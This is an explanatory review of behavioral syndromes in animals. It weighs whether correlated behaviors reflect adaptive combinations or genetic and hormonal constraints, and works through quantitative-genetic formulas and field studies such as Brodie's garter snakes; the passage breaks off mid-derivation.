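# Behavioral syndromes: adaptive combinations or constraints from limited plasticity?

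## What is a behavioral syndrome, and why does it need explaining?

A behavioral syndrome is a correlation, across individuals in a population, between behaviors in different contexts or situations. For example, in a population with an aggression syndrome, the animals that fight hardest for food also tend to fight hardest for territory. Biologists have reported syndromes in mammals, birds, lizards, amphibians, fish, mollusks and arthropods. Most of this work belongs to behavioral ecology, which explains behavior by its effects on survival and reproduction. Some syndromes are hard to explain this way because they include behavior that looks harmful to the animal itself.

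The streamside salamander, *Ambystoma barbouri*, is a well-studied case. Its larvae grow up in short-lived stream pools, some of which contain sunfish that eat them. Sih, Bell and Johnson (2004), in *Behavioral syndromes*, report that larvae that were more active than others without sunfish cues were also more active than others when those cues were present. Separate studies found that activity without predators went with faster growth, and that activity near sunfish led to heavy predation. A larva would therefore seem to do best by foraging actively in safe water and hiding when fish are present.

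The streamside salamander may not have had time to adapt to fish. It evolved fairly recently from an ancestor much like its sister species, *A. texanum*, which breeds in temporary ponds without fish. Sih, Kats and Maurer (2000), in *Does phylogenetic inertia explain the evolution of ineffective antipredator behavior*, reasoned that if lack of time were the explanation, streamside larvae should cope badly with sunfish but still better than *A. texanum*. Streamside larvae did make more of the sudden alarm moves that help larvae escape. But they also left their refuges more often and moved more once outside, whether or not fish were present. These effects cancelled out, and the streamside larvae survived no better than *A. texanum*. The species therefore seems to have evolved to be more active in general, which makes it more vulnerable to fish. Sih, Kats and Maurer suggest that selection favored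 activity and quick development because its pools dry up even sooner than the ponds of *A. texanum*. If so, the activity near sunfish is a carryover, a behavior that selection favors in one setting and that also appears in another, where it is harmful.

### Contexts, situations and types

Sih and colleagues define a context as a functional category of behavior, such as feeding, mating, parental care or avoiding predators. A situation is the set of conditions at one point in time, such as a pool with fish in it or the breeding season. A syndrome can link the same kind of behavior in two situations, as with the salamanders' activity. It can also link behaviors from different contexts, as in a fishing spider that attacks both prey and courting males.

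The syndrome is a property of the population. Each individual has a behavioral type, which is its position on the scale, such as more or less active. A single larva cannot show a syndrome, just as one person cannot show a correlation between height and weight.

Plasticity is an individual's ability to change its behavior to suit the conditions. A population can have considerable plasticity and still have a behavioral syndrome. For example, one larva might spend 60 percent of its time in the open when no fish are near and 30 percent when they are, while another spends 40 and 10 percent. Both respond sensibly to the danger, but the first is more exposed in either situation. If the rest of the population follows the same pattern, every individual's behavior changes but their ranking stays the same. The syndrome implies a limit to plasticity, because the first larva does not reduce its time in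 the open to 10 percent when fish are near, although another larva of its species can.

### Why the correlation is a puzzle

Behavioral ecologists had usually assumed that there was no such limit. In the standard models, an animal can always switch immediately to the best behavior for the conditions, and can switch back as often as it likes. Sih and colleagues contrast this with how biologists treat bodily development. A prey animal that grows a defensive spine may be unable to lose it after the predators have gone. Behavior seems much more flexible. A larva can stop moving in a moment, so there is no evident reason why its activity in safe water should be related to its activity near a fish.

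Natural selection should favor larvae that use this freedom. Selection acts through fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring an individual can expect to leave. If high activity raises fitness in one situation and lowers it in another, larvae that adjust their activity to each situation should leave the most offspring, and the correlation should fade over the generations. Bergmüller and Taborsky (2007), in *Adaptive behavioural syndromes due to strategic niche specialization*, call syndromes a challenge to evolutionary reasoning for this reason.

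The usual methods also made syndromes easy to miss. Many experiments had compared the average activity of prey with and without predators, but few had followed the same individuals across both conditions. In the example above, average activity falls from 50 percent to 20 percent when fish appear, which looks like a well-adapted response, but the averages don't show that the same larva is the most active in both conditions.

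### Three kinds of correlation

Measuring a syndrome is difficult because two sets of measurements can be correlated for more than one reason. The simplest measure is the phenotypic correlation (an organism's phenotype is the set of its observable traits). For example, a researcher scores each animal once for aggression and once for exploration, then correlates the scores. But a single score reflects both the animal's lasting tendencies and its state on the day. Garamszegi, Markó and colleagues (2015), in *Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic correlations*, give the example of temperature. If cold makes every bird less aggressive and less exploratory, the two scores will rise and fall together even if the birds don't differ by nature in either trait.

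The among-individual correlation excludes such passing states because it is the correlation between individuals' long-run averages for the two behaviors. Estimating it requires repeated measurements of the same animals. Dingemanse, Dochtermann and Nakagawa (2012) argue in *Defining behavioural syndromes and the role of 'syndrome deviation'* that only this correlation represents a syndrome.

The relation between the two is exact, given some simple assumptions. Treat each measurement as the sum of the population's mean, a lasting value for the individual, and a passing deviation that has nothing to do with the lasting value. The covariance of two behaviors is then the covariance of the lasting values plus the covariance of the deviations. Let R1 and R2 be the repeatabilities of the behaviors, meaning the share of the variance in each that comes from lasting differences among individuals. Dividing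 through by the standard deviations gives

r_P = r_A·√(R1·R2) + r_W·√((1−R1)(1−R2))

where r_P is the phenotypic correlation, r_A the correlation among individuals and r_W the correlation within them, that is, between the passing deviations.

If both behaviors have a repeatability of 0.4, which is about typical, the formula becomes r_P = 0.4·r_A + 0.6·r_W. A phenotypic correlation of 0.2 can then come from r_A = 0.5 and r_W = 0, or from r_A = 0 and r_W = 0.33. Only the first case is a syndrome. In the second, each animal's two behaviors rise and fall together from day to day, but the average levels of the two behaviors are uncorrelated across animals.

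The two parts can even have opposite signs. The review *The behaviour–performance continuum* (2025) describes a laboratory study by Agnani and Careau of 51 white-footed mice. Mice that sprinted faster on average ran less on their exercise wheels (a correlation of −0.52 among individuals), but a given mouse tended to run more on the wheel when it was also sprinting faster (+0.34 within individuals). If both traits had a repeatability of 0.4, the two effects would almost cancel, and a researcher who measured each mouse once would find almost no correlation.

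Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Garamszegi and Herczeg (2012), in *Behavioural syndromes, syndrome deviation and the within- and between-individual components*, accept that the distinction is important but doubt that field biologists can draw it. An animal cannot explore a new place and fight an intruder at the same moment, so the two scores never quite refer to the same state. The formula also assumes that r_W is the same for every individual, which may be false. And in their simulations, mixed models (the usual statistical tool for repeated measurements) separated the two components poorly at realistic sample sizes, such as 30 animals with three measurements each. Brommer and Class (2017), in *Phenotypic correlations capture between-individual correlations underlying behavioral syndromes*, compared 109 pairs of estimates from 30 studies of 22 species and found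 that the phenotypic correlation was, on average, a reasonable guide to the sign and size of the among-individual one. They add that this does not justify substituting one for the other in any particular study. So the older literature is probably mostly sound, but any single result based on one measurement per animal deserves some suspicion.

Correlations between behaviors can change from year to year. Over eight breeding seasons in Hungary, Garamszegi and colleagues scored male collared flycatchers for aggression, risk-taking and avoidance of a novel object. Aggression and risk-taking correlated positively throughout (0.32 overall), and this pair also had the strongest correlation among individuals. Aggression and novelty avoidance correlated positively in some years and negatively in others, partly depending on the population's age structure, so a researcher who studied them for only one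 season could have reported a syndrome in either direction.

The genetic correlation is narrower still, and measures how far inherited differences in one trait go with inherited differences in another. A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to offspring, and it often comes in several variants. Han and Dingemanse (2015), in *Effect of diet on the structure of animal personality*, name two ways genes can make behaviors correlate. One is pleiotropy, where a single gene affects two or more traits. In fruit flies, for example, the *for* gene underlies correlations between how larvae forage, how they deal with parasites and how adults forage. The other is linkage disequilibrium, a non-random association between variants of different genes. Suppose half the chromosomes in a population carry a variant that increases boldness, and half carry a variant of another gene that increases aggression.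 If the variants were combined at random, a quarter of the chromosomes would carry both. If 40 percent do, the variants are in linkage disequilibrium, and bold animals will tend to be aggressive even though no gene affects both behaviors. Recombination, the reshuffling of parental DNA when eggs and sperm form, gradually breaks down such associations unless something maintains them, but it does not break down pleiotropic links in this way.

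A syndrome can exist without a genetic correlation. Diet early in life can have lasting effects on several behaviors at once, and animals that grew up on different diets will then differ consistently in all of them. Whether the correlation is genetic matters because selection changes later generations only through what they inherit. In the streamside salamander, families of full siblings that were active without sunfish cues also tended to be active with them, which is evidence of a genetic correlation. But full siblings usually share a mother and an early environment as well as genes, so this method can overestimate the genetic correlation.

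### Two accounts

On the constraint account, behaviors correlate because a shared mechanism, such as a pleiotropic gene or a hormone that acts on several tissues, stops them from varying or evolving separately. Selection for one behavior then changes the other too, and if that change is harmful, neither behavior may reach its best value. The salamander's activity near sunfish would be a harmful side effect of selection for activity in safe water. The account must also explain why selection has not broken the link. Bergmüller and Taborsky list three conditions under which the link might persist: the harm is small, evolution has not yet had time to break the link, or separating the behaviors would do more harm than good.

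On the adaptive account, behaviors correlate because selection favored individuals with certain combinations. Its defenders point out that genetic correlations can evolve. If a pleiotropic gene, one that affects several traits, produces a harmful combination, selection should favor variants of other genes that modify its effects and weaken the correlation. Sih and colleagues note that artificial selection has broken seemingly tight correlations between the proportions of very small parts of the fruit fly's wing, though this evidence concerns anatomy rather than behavior. On this view, a correlation that lasts in nature presumably benefits the animals that have it.

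Bergmüller and Taborsky looked for a combination of this kind in *Neolamprologus pulcher*, a cichlid fish of Lake Tanganyika whose young stay on as helpers in a breeding pair's territory. A helper can wait to inherit the territory or leave early to breed elsewhere. A helper that will leave should explore and be ready to fight, while one that will stay should keep its aggression low and help with upkeep, such as digging sand out of the shelter, so that the breeders tolerate it. In a sample of 12 fish, the more exploratory helpers threatened intruders more (a correlation of 0.71). Helpers that threatened more also dug less (−0.69), but only when the breeding pair was present. Exploration and digging were unrelated, contrary to prediction. The sample was very small, and the study did not measure whether the combinations raised fitness. Still, because the link between aggression and digging depended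 on the breeders' presence, it is easier to explain as a strategy than as a fixed tie between the two behaviors.

Comparisons between populations offer a more general test, and Sih and colleagues set out what each account predicts. If a constraint links aggression and boldness, the correlation between them should be hard to break, so if it is positive in one population of a species, it should be positive in the others. Populations that are bolder on average should also be more aggressive on average. If the correlation is adaptive, it should vary with the environment, being strong where the combination is beneficial and weak or absent where it is not. Early work on sticklebacks, small fish that live in many separate lakes and streams, supported the adaptive account.

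The salamanders look more like a case of constraint. Populations with a history of exposure to predatory fish have evolved lower activity than populations without one, both when predators are present and when they are absent, so the populations have diverged along the correlation. But low activity in safe water could also be adaptive, because prey that cannot tell whether a predator is near may do best to keep still all the time. A correlation that differs between populations does not rule out constraint either. It must be able to change over the time that separates them, but it could still have limited adaptation in each of them for many generations.

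Bergmüller and Taborsky describe the two hypotheses as non-exclusive, and both could well be true of one species. In pools without fish, selection might have linked high activity to fast growth through a hormone that controls both. The same hormone might then keep the larvae too active once sunfish arrive.

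## How could a shared mechanism hold two behaviors together at a cost?

On the constraint account, selection for quick attacks on prey could also make female fishing spiders quicker to attack courting males. This explanation works only if the link between the two behaviors is hard to undo. Biologists have proposed several kinds of link, and some should last much longer than others.

### What could link two behaviors

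The simplest link is a pleiotropic gene, one that affects several traits. The review *Fish personality* (2023) describes experiments by Norton and colleagues on zebrafish with a mutation in a single gene, *fgfr1a*, which encodes a growth-factor receptor. The mutants explored more than other zebrafish and were more aggressive when facing a mirror. Their brains contained unusually little histamine, a signaling chemical, and a drug that blocks histamine's breakdown reversed the behavioral changes. One mutation therefore seems to have altered both behaviors through one chemical. But the experiments compared the averages of different strains, so they don't show that the more aggressive individuals within a population are also the more exploratory ones. Natural variants of this gene may also have no effect on the behavior of wild zebrafish.

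Pleiotropy is hard to avoid when two traits draw on the same limited resource. As *Evolution of sex-specific pace-of-life syndromes* explains, any gene variant that makes an animal invest more in one trait must affect the other. Variants of separate genes can also be inherited as a block if they lie in an inversion, a stretch of chromosome that has flipped around, because recombination rarely breaks it up. Inversions of this kind are fairly rare.

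Hormones offer a wider link because they travel in the blood and act on many tissues. In vertebrates, hundreds to thousands of genes have sites through which testosterone can affect their activity. Wittman, Robinson and colleagues (2021), in *Hormonal pleiotropy structures genetic covariance*, tested whether the hormone can shape inherited correlations between traits. They bred brown anole lizards from 60 males and 120 females. When the young were three months old, the team gave some of them implants that released testosterone and gave their siblings empty implants. Five months later they measured body length and the size and color of the dewlap, a throat ornament that is larger in males. They used the resemblance among relatives to estimate each group's G matrix, the table of inherited variances and covariances. The matrices of untreated females and males differed significantly, but testosterone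 made the females' matrix statistically indistinguishable from the males'.

None of these traits is a behavior, but the experiment shows that a single hormone can change which traits vary together. It also suggests one way to escape the constraint. Male and female anoles share nearly all their genes, but a difference in hormone level is enough to give them different correlations. Ketterson and Nolan (1999), in *Adaptation, Exaptation, and Constraint*, describe another way, in which individual tissues become more or less sensitive to the hormone while its level stays the same. If selection adjusted the tissues one by one, all the resulting traits could be adaptations even though they share a hormone. To test whether a hormone imposes a constraint, they propose giving animals extra hormone and measuring the effects on fitness. If a change in one trait would be beneficial by itself, but the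 hormone's combined effects are harmful, that is evidence of constraint.

Duckworth (2010), in *Evolution of Personality*, doubts that circulating hormones are the main cause of lasting differences in behavior, because their levels can change so quickly. On this view, the hormonal differences are more likely to result from personality. Biologists had rarely tested that possibility in 2010 but have since examined it in bluebirds. Duckworth looks for the cause in parts of the body that change more slowly. A bird can respond to an intruder in a moment, but how aggressively it responds depends on its brain anatomy, the connections among its neurons and the distribution of its hormone receptors. Rewiring an adult brain takes at least several weeks and sometimes years, and nervous tissue takes a lot of resources to build and maintain. The parts also have to work together, so a change in one may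 impair the whole system in any environment.

Duckworth suggests that inflexibility may be the default and that correlations arise afterwards, whereas behavioral ecologists had mostly asked why selection would make animals inflexible. An animal that cannot easily switch between ways of behaving does best to specialize, and selection then favors other traits that suit its specialty. A bird that is always aggressive might do better if it also settled where territories are worth fighting over. This argument combines the constraint and adaptive accounts, since a constraint keeps each animal consistent while selection determines which behaviors go together. If it is right, the correlations should differ among populations with different ways of life, as they do in sticklebacks.

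The weak point in this argument is the inference that behavior is fixed because the tissues behind it change slowly. A salamander larva doesn't need new neurons to stop moving when it smells a fish, and it is not obvious why it would need new neurons to stay still for longer. Duckworth accepts that biologists know too little about how individual differences develop to settle such questions. It is also unexplained why the same few traits, such as boldness, aggressiveness and activity, should be inflexible in so many species.

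Behaviors might correlate even without a shared gene or hormone, if one behavior limits an animal's options for others. Dubois and Giraldeau (2014), in *How the cascading effects of a single behavioral trait can generate personality*, explored this idea with a computer simulation. Twenty animals foraged on a grid of 144 locations, 40 of which held food, and predation risk rose across four strips with distance from a refuge. Ten animals were bold and ten were shy, and the only built-in difference between them was the greatest risk they would accept, 0.9 for the bold and 0.1 for the shy. In one version the strips carried risks of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so a shy animal on its own could use only the safest strip, while a bold one could go anywhere. Each animal either searched for food itself or joined others at food they had found, depending on which had worked better for it so far.

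When danger was low everywhere, boldness did not affect how much the animals clustered. When danger rose steeply, the shy animals crowded near the refuge and had more neighbors, so they looked more sociable. They did this even in a version of the model where neighbors gave no protection, so they were avoiding dangerous ground rather than seeking company. Shy animals joined others at food more often than bold ones did if they could notice only finds right next to them, but less often if they could see the whole grid.

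A link of this kind should weaken as soon as the predators leave, so it could explain correlations that appear only in dangerous places. It does not explain why boldness itself is fixed, because that is an assumption of the simulation. If boldness ran in families, sociability would run in the same families wherever predators were common. A breeding study there would find a genetic correlation between the two, even though genes affected sociability only through boldness.

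### The response to selection

How much harm a link does depends on how strongly selection acts on each behavior. The standard equation for this is

Δz = Gβ

which the geneticist Russell Lande published in 1979. Hansen and Houle (2008), in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, set out its terms. Δz is the change in the average of each trait from one generation to the next. β, the selection gradient, gives the strength of direct selection on each trait, meaning how much relative fitness changes when that trait increases by one unit and the others stay the same. G contains the additive genetic variance of each trait, which is roughly the part of the variation that parents pass on predictably, and the covariances between traits. For two traits, the equation becomes

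Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

In each line, one term is the trait's direct response to selection, and the other is its correlated response, the change caused by selection on the other trait.

Let trait 1 be a spider's aggression toward prey and trait 2 her aggression toward mates. Suppose both have a genetic variance of 1 and the genetic correlation between them is 0.6, so that the covariance is also 0.6. Selection favors aggression toward prey (β₁ = +0.5) and opposes aggression toward mates, but less strongly (β₂ = −0.2). Then

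Δz₁ = 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.38

Δz₂ = 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.10

Aggression toward mates rises by 0.10 although selection opposes it. Without the correlation, it would fall by 0.20. The correlation also reduces the rise in aggression toward prey from 0.50 to 0.38. With these selection strengths, any correlation above 0.4 is enough to make aggression toward mates increase.

A genetic correlation of 0.6 is high but not unrealistic. *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird* reports a genetic correlation of −0.75 between aggression during handling and docility in wild blue tit nestlings.

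The population still becomes better adapted overall. When selection is weak, average fitness rises each generation by about the sum of each trait's change multiplied by its selection gradient. The gain here is 0.5 × 0.38 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.17, compared with 0.29 if the traits were uncorrelated, so the correlation removes about 40 percent of it. But if selection favored both kinds of aggression, with gradients of +0.5 and +0.2, the same correlation would raise the gain from 0.29 to 0.41. So whether a correlation is a constraint depends on the direction of selection.

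### Why the cost should be temporary

The example covers a single generation. Selection on aggression toward prey will weaken as the population approaches the best level for that behavior, and selection against aggression toward mates will strengthen as that behavior moves further from its best level. Eventually the second pressure should outweigh the first.

Via and Lande (1985), in *Genotype-Environment Interaction and the Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity*, modeled a closely related case, one trait expressed in two environments, such as an insect's growth on two host plants. They treated the trait's values in the two environments as two genetically correlated traits. In their model, the population eventually reaches the best value in each environment unless the correlation is exactly 1 or −1, the genetic variation runs out, or plasticity itself reduces fitness. A high correlation delays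 this and can temporarily make the population worse adapted to one environment. Change in opposite directions proceeds at a rate proportional to 1 − r, where r is the genetic correlation.

The same reasoning applies to the spiders. Suppose the best level of aggression toward prey is 5 units above the starting point, the best level toward mates is 2 units below it, and selection on each trait is 0.1 times the remaining distance to that trait's best level. The first generation then matches the example above. Repeating the calculation with G held fixed gives these results for aggression toward mates.

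| Genetic correlation | Change in first generation | Highest point above start | Generations to cover 90% of the distance to the best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0 | 22 |
| 0.6 | +0.10 | 0.23 | 71 |
| 0.9 | +0.25 | 0.99 | 285 |
| 1 | +0.30 | 1.50 | never |

With a correlation of 0.6, aggression toward mates is above its starting level for 11 generations and then drops below that level. Only a perfect correlation produces a permanent compromise, with both behaviors settling at 1.5, which is too low for catching prey and too high for mating.

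A correlation well below 1 cannot by itself explain why a harmful behavior has lasted for thousands of generations under steady selection, which seriously limits the constraint account. But selection may not be steady. If the best levels of the two behaviors change every 50 generations or so, a population with a correlation of 0.9 may never reach them. Adaptation is also very slow in one of Via and Lande's two environments if few individuals live there, and it may hardly begin until the population is close to the best value in the common environment. Adaptation to fish may be similarly slow in the streamside salamander if most of its larvae grow up without them.

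The calculation also assumes that G stays the same. Via and Lande justify this by assuming large populations and weak selection, so that mutation replaces the variation that selection removes. But G may change, and if the correlation weakened, the detour would be shorter.

Some evidence suggests that G can matter for longer than the theory implies. Hansen and Houle compared wing shape in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* with that of seven related species. Nearly all the differences between species lay in directions in which *D. melanogaster* has much more genetic variation than average, and even the least variable of these directions had more than twice the average. This pattern held across more than 50 million years of evolution. Genetic variation may have steered wing evolution, perhaps because mutation kept producing the same kinds of variation. But selection might have shaped both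 the variation and the differences between species, and random change also tends to follow the directions with the most variation.

### Autonomy

To compare constraints across species, biologists need a measure that doesn't depend on a particular pattern of selection. Hansen and Houle proposed autonomy, the fraction of a trait's genetic variation that is independent of the other traits. Equivalently, it is the trait's response to selection when the other traits cannot change, divided by its response when they can. For two traits, autonomy equals 1 − r², where r is the genetic correlation between them.

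In the spider example, aggression toward mates stays constant if selection against it has a strength of 0.3, because 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0. Aggression toward prey then rises by 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.32, compared with 0.50 if selection acted on it alone. The autonomy is 0.32/0.50 = 0.64, which equals 1 − 0.6². With a correlation of 0.6, a behavior can therefore still make nearly two-thirds of its unconstrained response when the other behavior cannot change.

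Selection can also favor a combination of changes in the two traits, such as more of one and less of the other. Average autonomy is the mean over all directions of selection, weighted equally. For two traits with equal variances it is √(1 − r²), or 0.80 in the example. An average of 1 would mean no constraint, and an average near 0 would mean that the population could hardly evolve in at least one direction.

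Autonomy depends on which traits a researcher measures. If aggression toward prey is also tied to growth rate, and growth rate must stay the same, then a study of the two kinds of aggression alone will overestimate how freely they can evolve.

### How strong are the constraints on behavior?

Dochtermann and Dingemanse (2013), in *Behavioral syndromes as evolutionary constraints*, made the first general estimate for behavior. They searched about 900 articles for genetic correlations or covariances between behaviors and found 35 usable matrices from 15 studies. Each covered two to six behaviors. The animals included sticklebacks (four studies), great tits, mice, dogs, bighorn sheep, garter snakes, water fleas and several insects. They kept statistically nonsignificant correlations because dropping them would have exaggerated the constraint.

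They worked with whole matrices because pairwise correlations can be misleading. If an animal divides a fixed number of hours among feeding, guarding and courting, selection cannot increase all three. Yet if the time spent on each varies equally, the correlation between any two is −0.5, which looks moderate.

Dochtermann and Dingemanse corrected the raw autonomy values for two effects. Average autonomy falls below 1 whenever traits have unequal variances, even if their covariances are all zero, and small samples produce some covariance by chance. For each matrix, they generated 1,000 random data sets with the same sample size and variances as the original study but with true covariances of zero. They then divided the observed autonomy by the mean autonomy of these data sets, which ranged from 0.915 to nearly 1 across matrices. For one stickleback population, the observed autonomy was 0.455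 and the mean for the random data sets was 0.939, so the corrected autonomy was 0.485.

The average across studies was 0.67, with a standard error of 0.08, which is significantly below 1. Dochtermann and Dingemanse describe this as a 33 percent reduction in the capacity to respond to selection. A correlation of 0.74 between two behaviors with equal variances would produce about the same reduction.

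For comparison, Dochtermann and Dingemanse took the average genetic correlations from an earlier review, 0.47 for morphological traits such as body size and 0.53 for life-history traits such as age at first breeding. They calculated that these correspond to autonomies of 0.87 and 0.82, or constraints of 13 and 18 percent. This suggests that behaviors may be more constrained than other traits, which would be surprising given how flexible behavior seems. But the comparison is weak. Autonomy falls faster as correlations get stronger, so calculating it from an average correlation probably underestimates the constraint on morphology and life history. For example, two pairs of traits with correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 have a mean autonomy of about 0.72, but their average correlation of 0.5 gives 0.87. Dochtermann and Dingemanse say that it is still unclear whether behavior is more constrained.

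The estimate for behavior could be biased in either direction. Researchers who study syndromes probably choose behaviors they expect to be correlated, which would make the constraint look stronger than is typical. Dochtermann and Dingemanse also left out seven matrices with estimated correlations of 1 or more. Such values are statistical artifacts, but they may be more common when the true correlation is high, so excluding them could make the constraint look weaker. Brommer (2014), in *Using average autonomy to test whether behavioral syndromes constrain evolution*, adds that it is often unclear whether a particular syndrome's autonomy amounts to a significant constraint, and proposes a test that accounts for the uncertainty in the syndrome's variances and covariances.

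### Potential constraint and actual constraint

The 33 percent figure measures potential constraint. Average autonomy counts every direction of selection equally, including directions in which selection may never act, and it assumes that the population must not change in any other direction. Hansen and Houle show that without the second assumption, the average response in the direction of selection depends only on the variances, so correlations make no difference on average. The spider example illustrates why. The correlation reduced the gain in fitness by 0.12 (from 0.29 to 0.17) when selection favored opposite changes, and raised it by the same amount (from 0.29 to 0.41) when selection favored both kinds of aggression.

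To find out how much genetic correlations actually constrain evolution, researchers also need to measure selection. Agrawal and Stinchcombe (2009), in *How much do genetic covariances alter the rate of adaptation?*, used published data to compare how fast fitness should rise with the observed G matrix and with all its covariances set to zero. They found no overall tendency for covariances to slow adaptation, though they warn that the data were uneven in quality. *Assessing Multivariate Constraints to Evolution across Ten Long-Term Avian Studies* reports a clearer effect, with genetic correlations reducing the predicted gain in fitness under current selection by an average of 28 percent across ten bird populations, and significantly in four of them. Neither analysis dealt specifically with behavioral syndromes, so there is good evidence that correlations could slow the evolution of behavior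 considerably, but much less evidence that they are doing so.

Average autonomy also cannot show how the correlations arose. A covariance of 0.6 has the same effect on the next generation whether it comes from pleiotropy or from linkage disequilibrium built up by past selection. The effects may differ in later generations, because a pleiotropic link is harder to break and breaking it may require gene duplication or another major molecular change. A strong constraint today is compatible with the adaptive account, because past selection may have favored a combination that is now a hindrance. Dochtermann and Dingemanse propose an experiment to distinguish the two mechanisms. In a species where aggressive animals also tend to be bold, researchers would breed only from animals that are aggressive but shy. The population should come to consist of aggressive, shy animals if linkage disequilibrium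 is the main cause of the correlation, but the two behaviors should be much harder to separate if the main cause is pleiotropy.

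## How could selection build a correlation that pays?

The adaptive account relies on correlational selection, in which the benefit of one trait depends on the level of another. For example, boldness might help an aggressive animal win territory but lead a docile one into fights that it loses. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, recounts that field biologists used to measure selection on one trait at a time, which cannot reveal such an effect. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, provided a method that can reveal it and applied the method to sparrows and bugs that had survived or died in storms.

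### Measuring selection on combinations

The method is a regression. A researcher measures two traits and the fitness of many individuals, divides each individual's fitness by the population average to get its relative fitness w, and fits the equation

w = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + ½γ₁₁z₁² + ½γ₂₂z₂² + γ₁₂z₁z₂ + ε

Here z₁ and z₂ are the individual's deviations from the average for each trait, usually in standard deviations, α is a constant and ε is the error. β₁ and β₂ are the selection gradients from the response equation. γ₁₁ and γ₂₂ describe how the relation between each trait and fitness curves. A negative value means that the curve bends downward, as it does when intermediate animals do best, and a positive value means that it bends upward. (Researchers who fit plain squared terms must double the coefficients to get γ₁₁ and γ₂₂, but γ₁₂ needs no such correction.)

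The cross term, γ₁₂z₁z₂, represents correlational selection. The effect on fitness of a small increase in trait 1 is β₁ + γ₁₁z₁ + γ₁₂z₂, so the benefit of increasing trait 1 depends on the animal's value for trait 2 unless γ₁₂ is zero.

Suppose that γ₁₂ is 0.3 for boldness and aggression, that all the other gradients are zero, and that the two traits start out uncorrelated. The equation reduces to w = 1 + 0.3z₁z₂. An animal one standard deviation above average in both traits, or one below in both, has a relative fitness of 1.3. An animal one standard deviation above average in one trait and one below in the other has a relative fitness of 0.7. Boldness therefore raises fitness in aggressive animals and lowers it in docile ones. A study of boldness alone would find no selection, because these two effects cancel. But if the differences in fitness come from survival, the correlation between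 boldness and aggression rises from 0 before selection to 0.3 among the survivors.

Phillips and Arnold (1989), in *Visualizing Multivariate Selection*, recommend analyzing such cases along axes that combine the traits. In the example, fitness plotted against the two traits forms a saddle-shaped surface. Along the diagonal from shy and docile to bold and aggressive, fitness is lowest in the middle and rises toward both ends. Along the other diagonal, it is highest in the middle. Selection therefore spreads the population out along the first diagonal and narrows it along the second.

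A population cannot stay in the middle of a saddle for long. If chance makes the average animal 0.1 standard deviations bolder and more aggressive, each trait has a selection gradient of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 in the same direction, and the population keeps moving that way until most animals are bold and aggressive. A mixture of types can last only if something else maintains it, and one possibility is selection against extremes. If γ₁₁ and γ₂₂ were both −0.5 in the example, the saddle would become a ridge with its peak at the average animal. Fitness would fall in every direction from the peak, but four times as steeply for mismatched combinations as for matched ones.

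### Stripes and escape in garter snakes

Brodie (1992), in *Correlational Selection for Color Pattern and Antipredator Behavior in the Garter Snake*, found selection on the combination of these two traits in the northwestern garter snake, *Thamnophis ordinoides*. Color pattern is not a behavior, so its correlation with antipredator behavior is not a behavioral syndrome, but the same theory applies.

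In a single population, some of these snakes have three bright stripes, some have spots and some have no markings. They also differ in how they flee. Some crawl away in a straight line, while others make reversals, sudden changes of direction that probably help a snake blend into its background. The better tactic may depend on the snake's pattern. Stripes give the eye no fixed point to follow, so a striped snake seems to move more slowly than it does, or not at all. Spots make movement easier to see. A striped snake should therefore do best by fleeing straight, and a spotted or plain one by reversing and hiding.

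Over three years, Brodie collected 126 female snakes near a creek in Oregon, and they produced 646 young in the laboratory. During the young snakes' first six days, Brodie scored each one for stripes, reversals, sprint speed and the distance it crawled before turning to face the threat. Brodie then marked them by clipping some of their belly scales and released them in a small clearing between a stream and a road. In 89 days of searching, Brodie found 101 of them again (15.6 percent) and counted these as having survived their first year.

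None of the four traits predicted survival by itself. Of the 14 gradients in the analysis (four slopes, four curvatures and six cross terms), only the cross term for stripes and reversals was significant, at −0.268 with a standard error of 0.097. The negative sign means that snakes high in one trait and low in the other did best. Based on that term alone, a snake one standard deviation above average in stripes and one below in reversals had about a 19 percent chance of being found again, compared with about 11 percent for a snake one standard deviation above average in both.

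The statistical support is moderate. Ordinary regression is poorly suited to an outcome with only two values, so Brodie repeated the analysis with logistic regression. The same cross term stood out, but after correction for the 14 tests its P value was 0.15, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. However, adding all six cross terms together significantly improved the logistic model.

Some of the missing snakes may also have been alive. Few had probably emigrated, since Brodie found no marked snakes in clearings one or two kilometers away. But if the illusion that fools birds also fools people, the searchers would have overlooked some of the snakes that were best at escaping, which would make the measured effect too small. The role of birds is an inference from the predators in the area. Steller's jay was the only bird Brodie saw taking young snakes there.

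The genetic data fit the same explanation. Brodie had already used families from this population to estimate its G matrix, and the genetic correlation between stripes and reversals was negative, like the selection gradient. *A test of the hypothesis that correlational selection generates genetic correlations* (2012) uses the theory to predict that the genetic correlation should have the same sign as the gradient and should be stronger where the gradient is stronger. Data from a single population can test only the prediction about sign. Brodie thinks selection probably created the correlation but does not rule out other causes, such as mutations that happened to affect both traits.

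The saddle-shaped fitness surface makes it harder to explain why the population still contains both kinds of snake. Brodie suggests frequency-dependent selection, in which a combination does better when it is rare. For example, if birds got better at catching the more common kind of snake, the population would move back toward the middle whenever one kind began to take over.

### From survivors to offspring

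A correlation among survivors affects the next generation only as far as it is inherited. Phillips and Arnold give the change that selection makes to the G matrix within one generation as

ΔG = G(γ − ββᵀ)G

where γ is the table of curvatures and cross terms, β is the list of selection gradients, and ββᵀ is the table of their products. The formula assumes that the traits follow a normal distribution.

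The ββᵀ term is the effect of directional selection, which changes trait averages. For the covariance between two traits, it equals minus the product of their responses. In the earlier spider example, aggression toward prey rose by 0.38 and aggression toward mates by 0.10, so directional selection would lower their genetic covariance by 0.038, from 0.60 to about 0.56. Directional selection can therefore slightly reduce the covariance that is holding adaptation back. If the two traits respond in opposite directions, it increases a positive covariance.

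The γ part is the effect of selection on variation and on combinations. If there is only correlational selection, the formula for two traits becomes

ΔG₁₂ = γ₁₂(G₁₂² + G₁₁G₂₂)

ΔG₁₁ = 2γ₁₂G₁₁G₁₂

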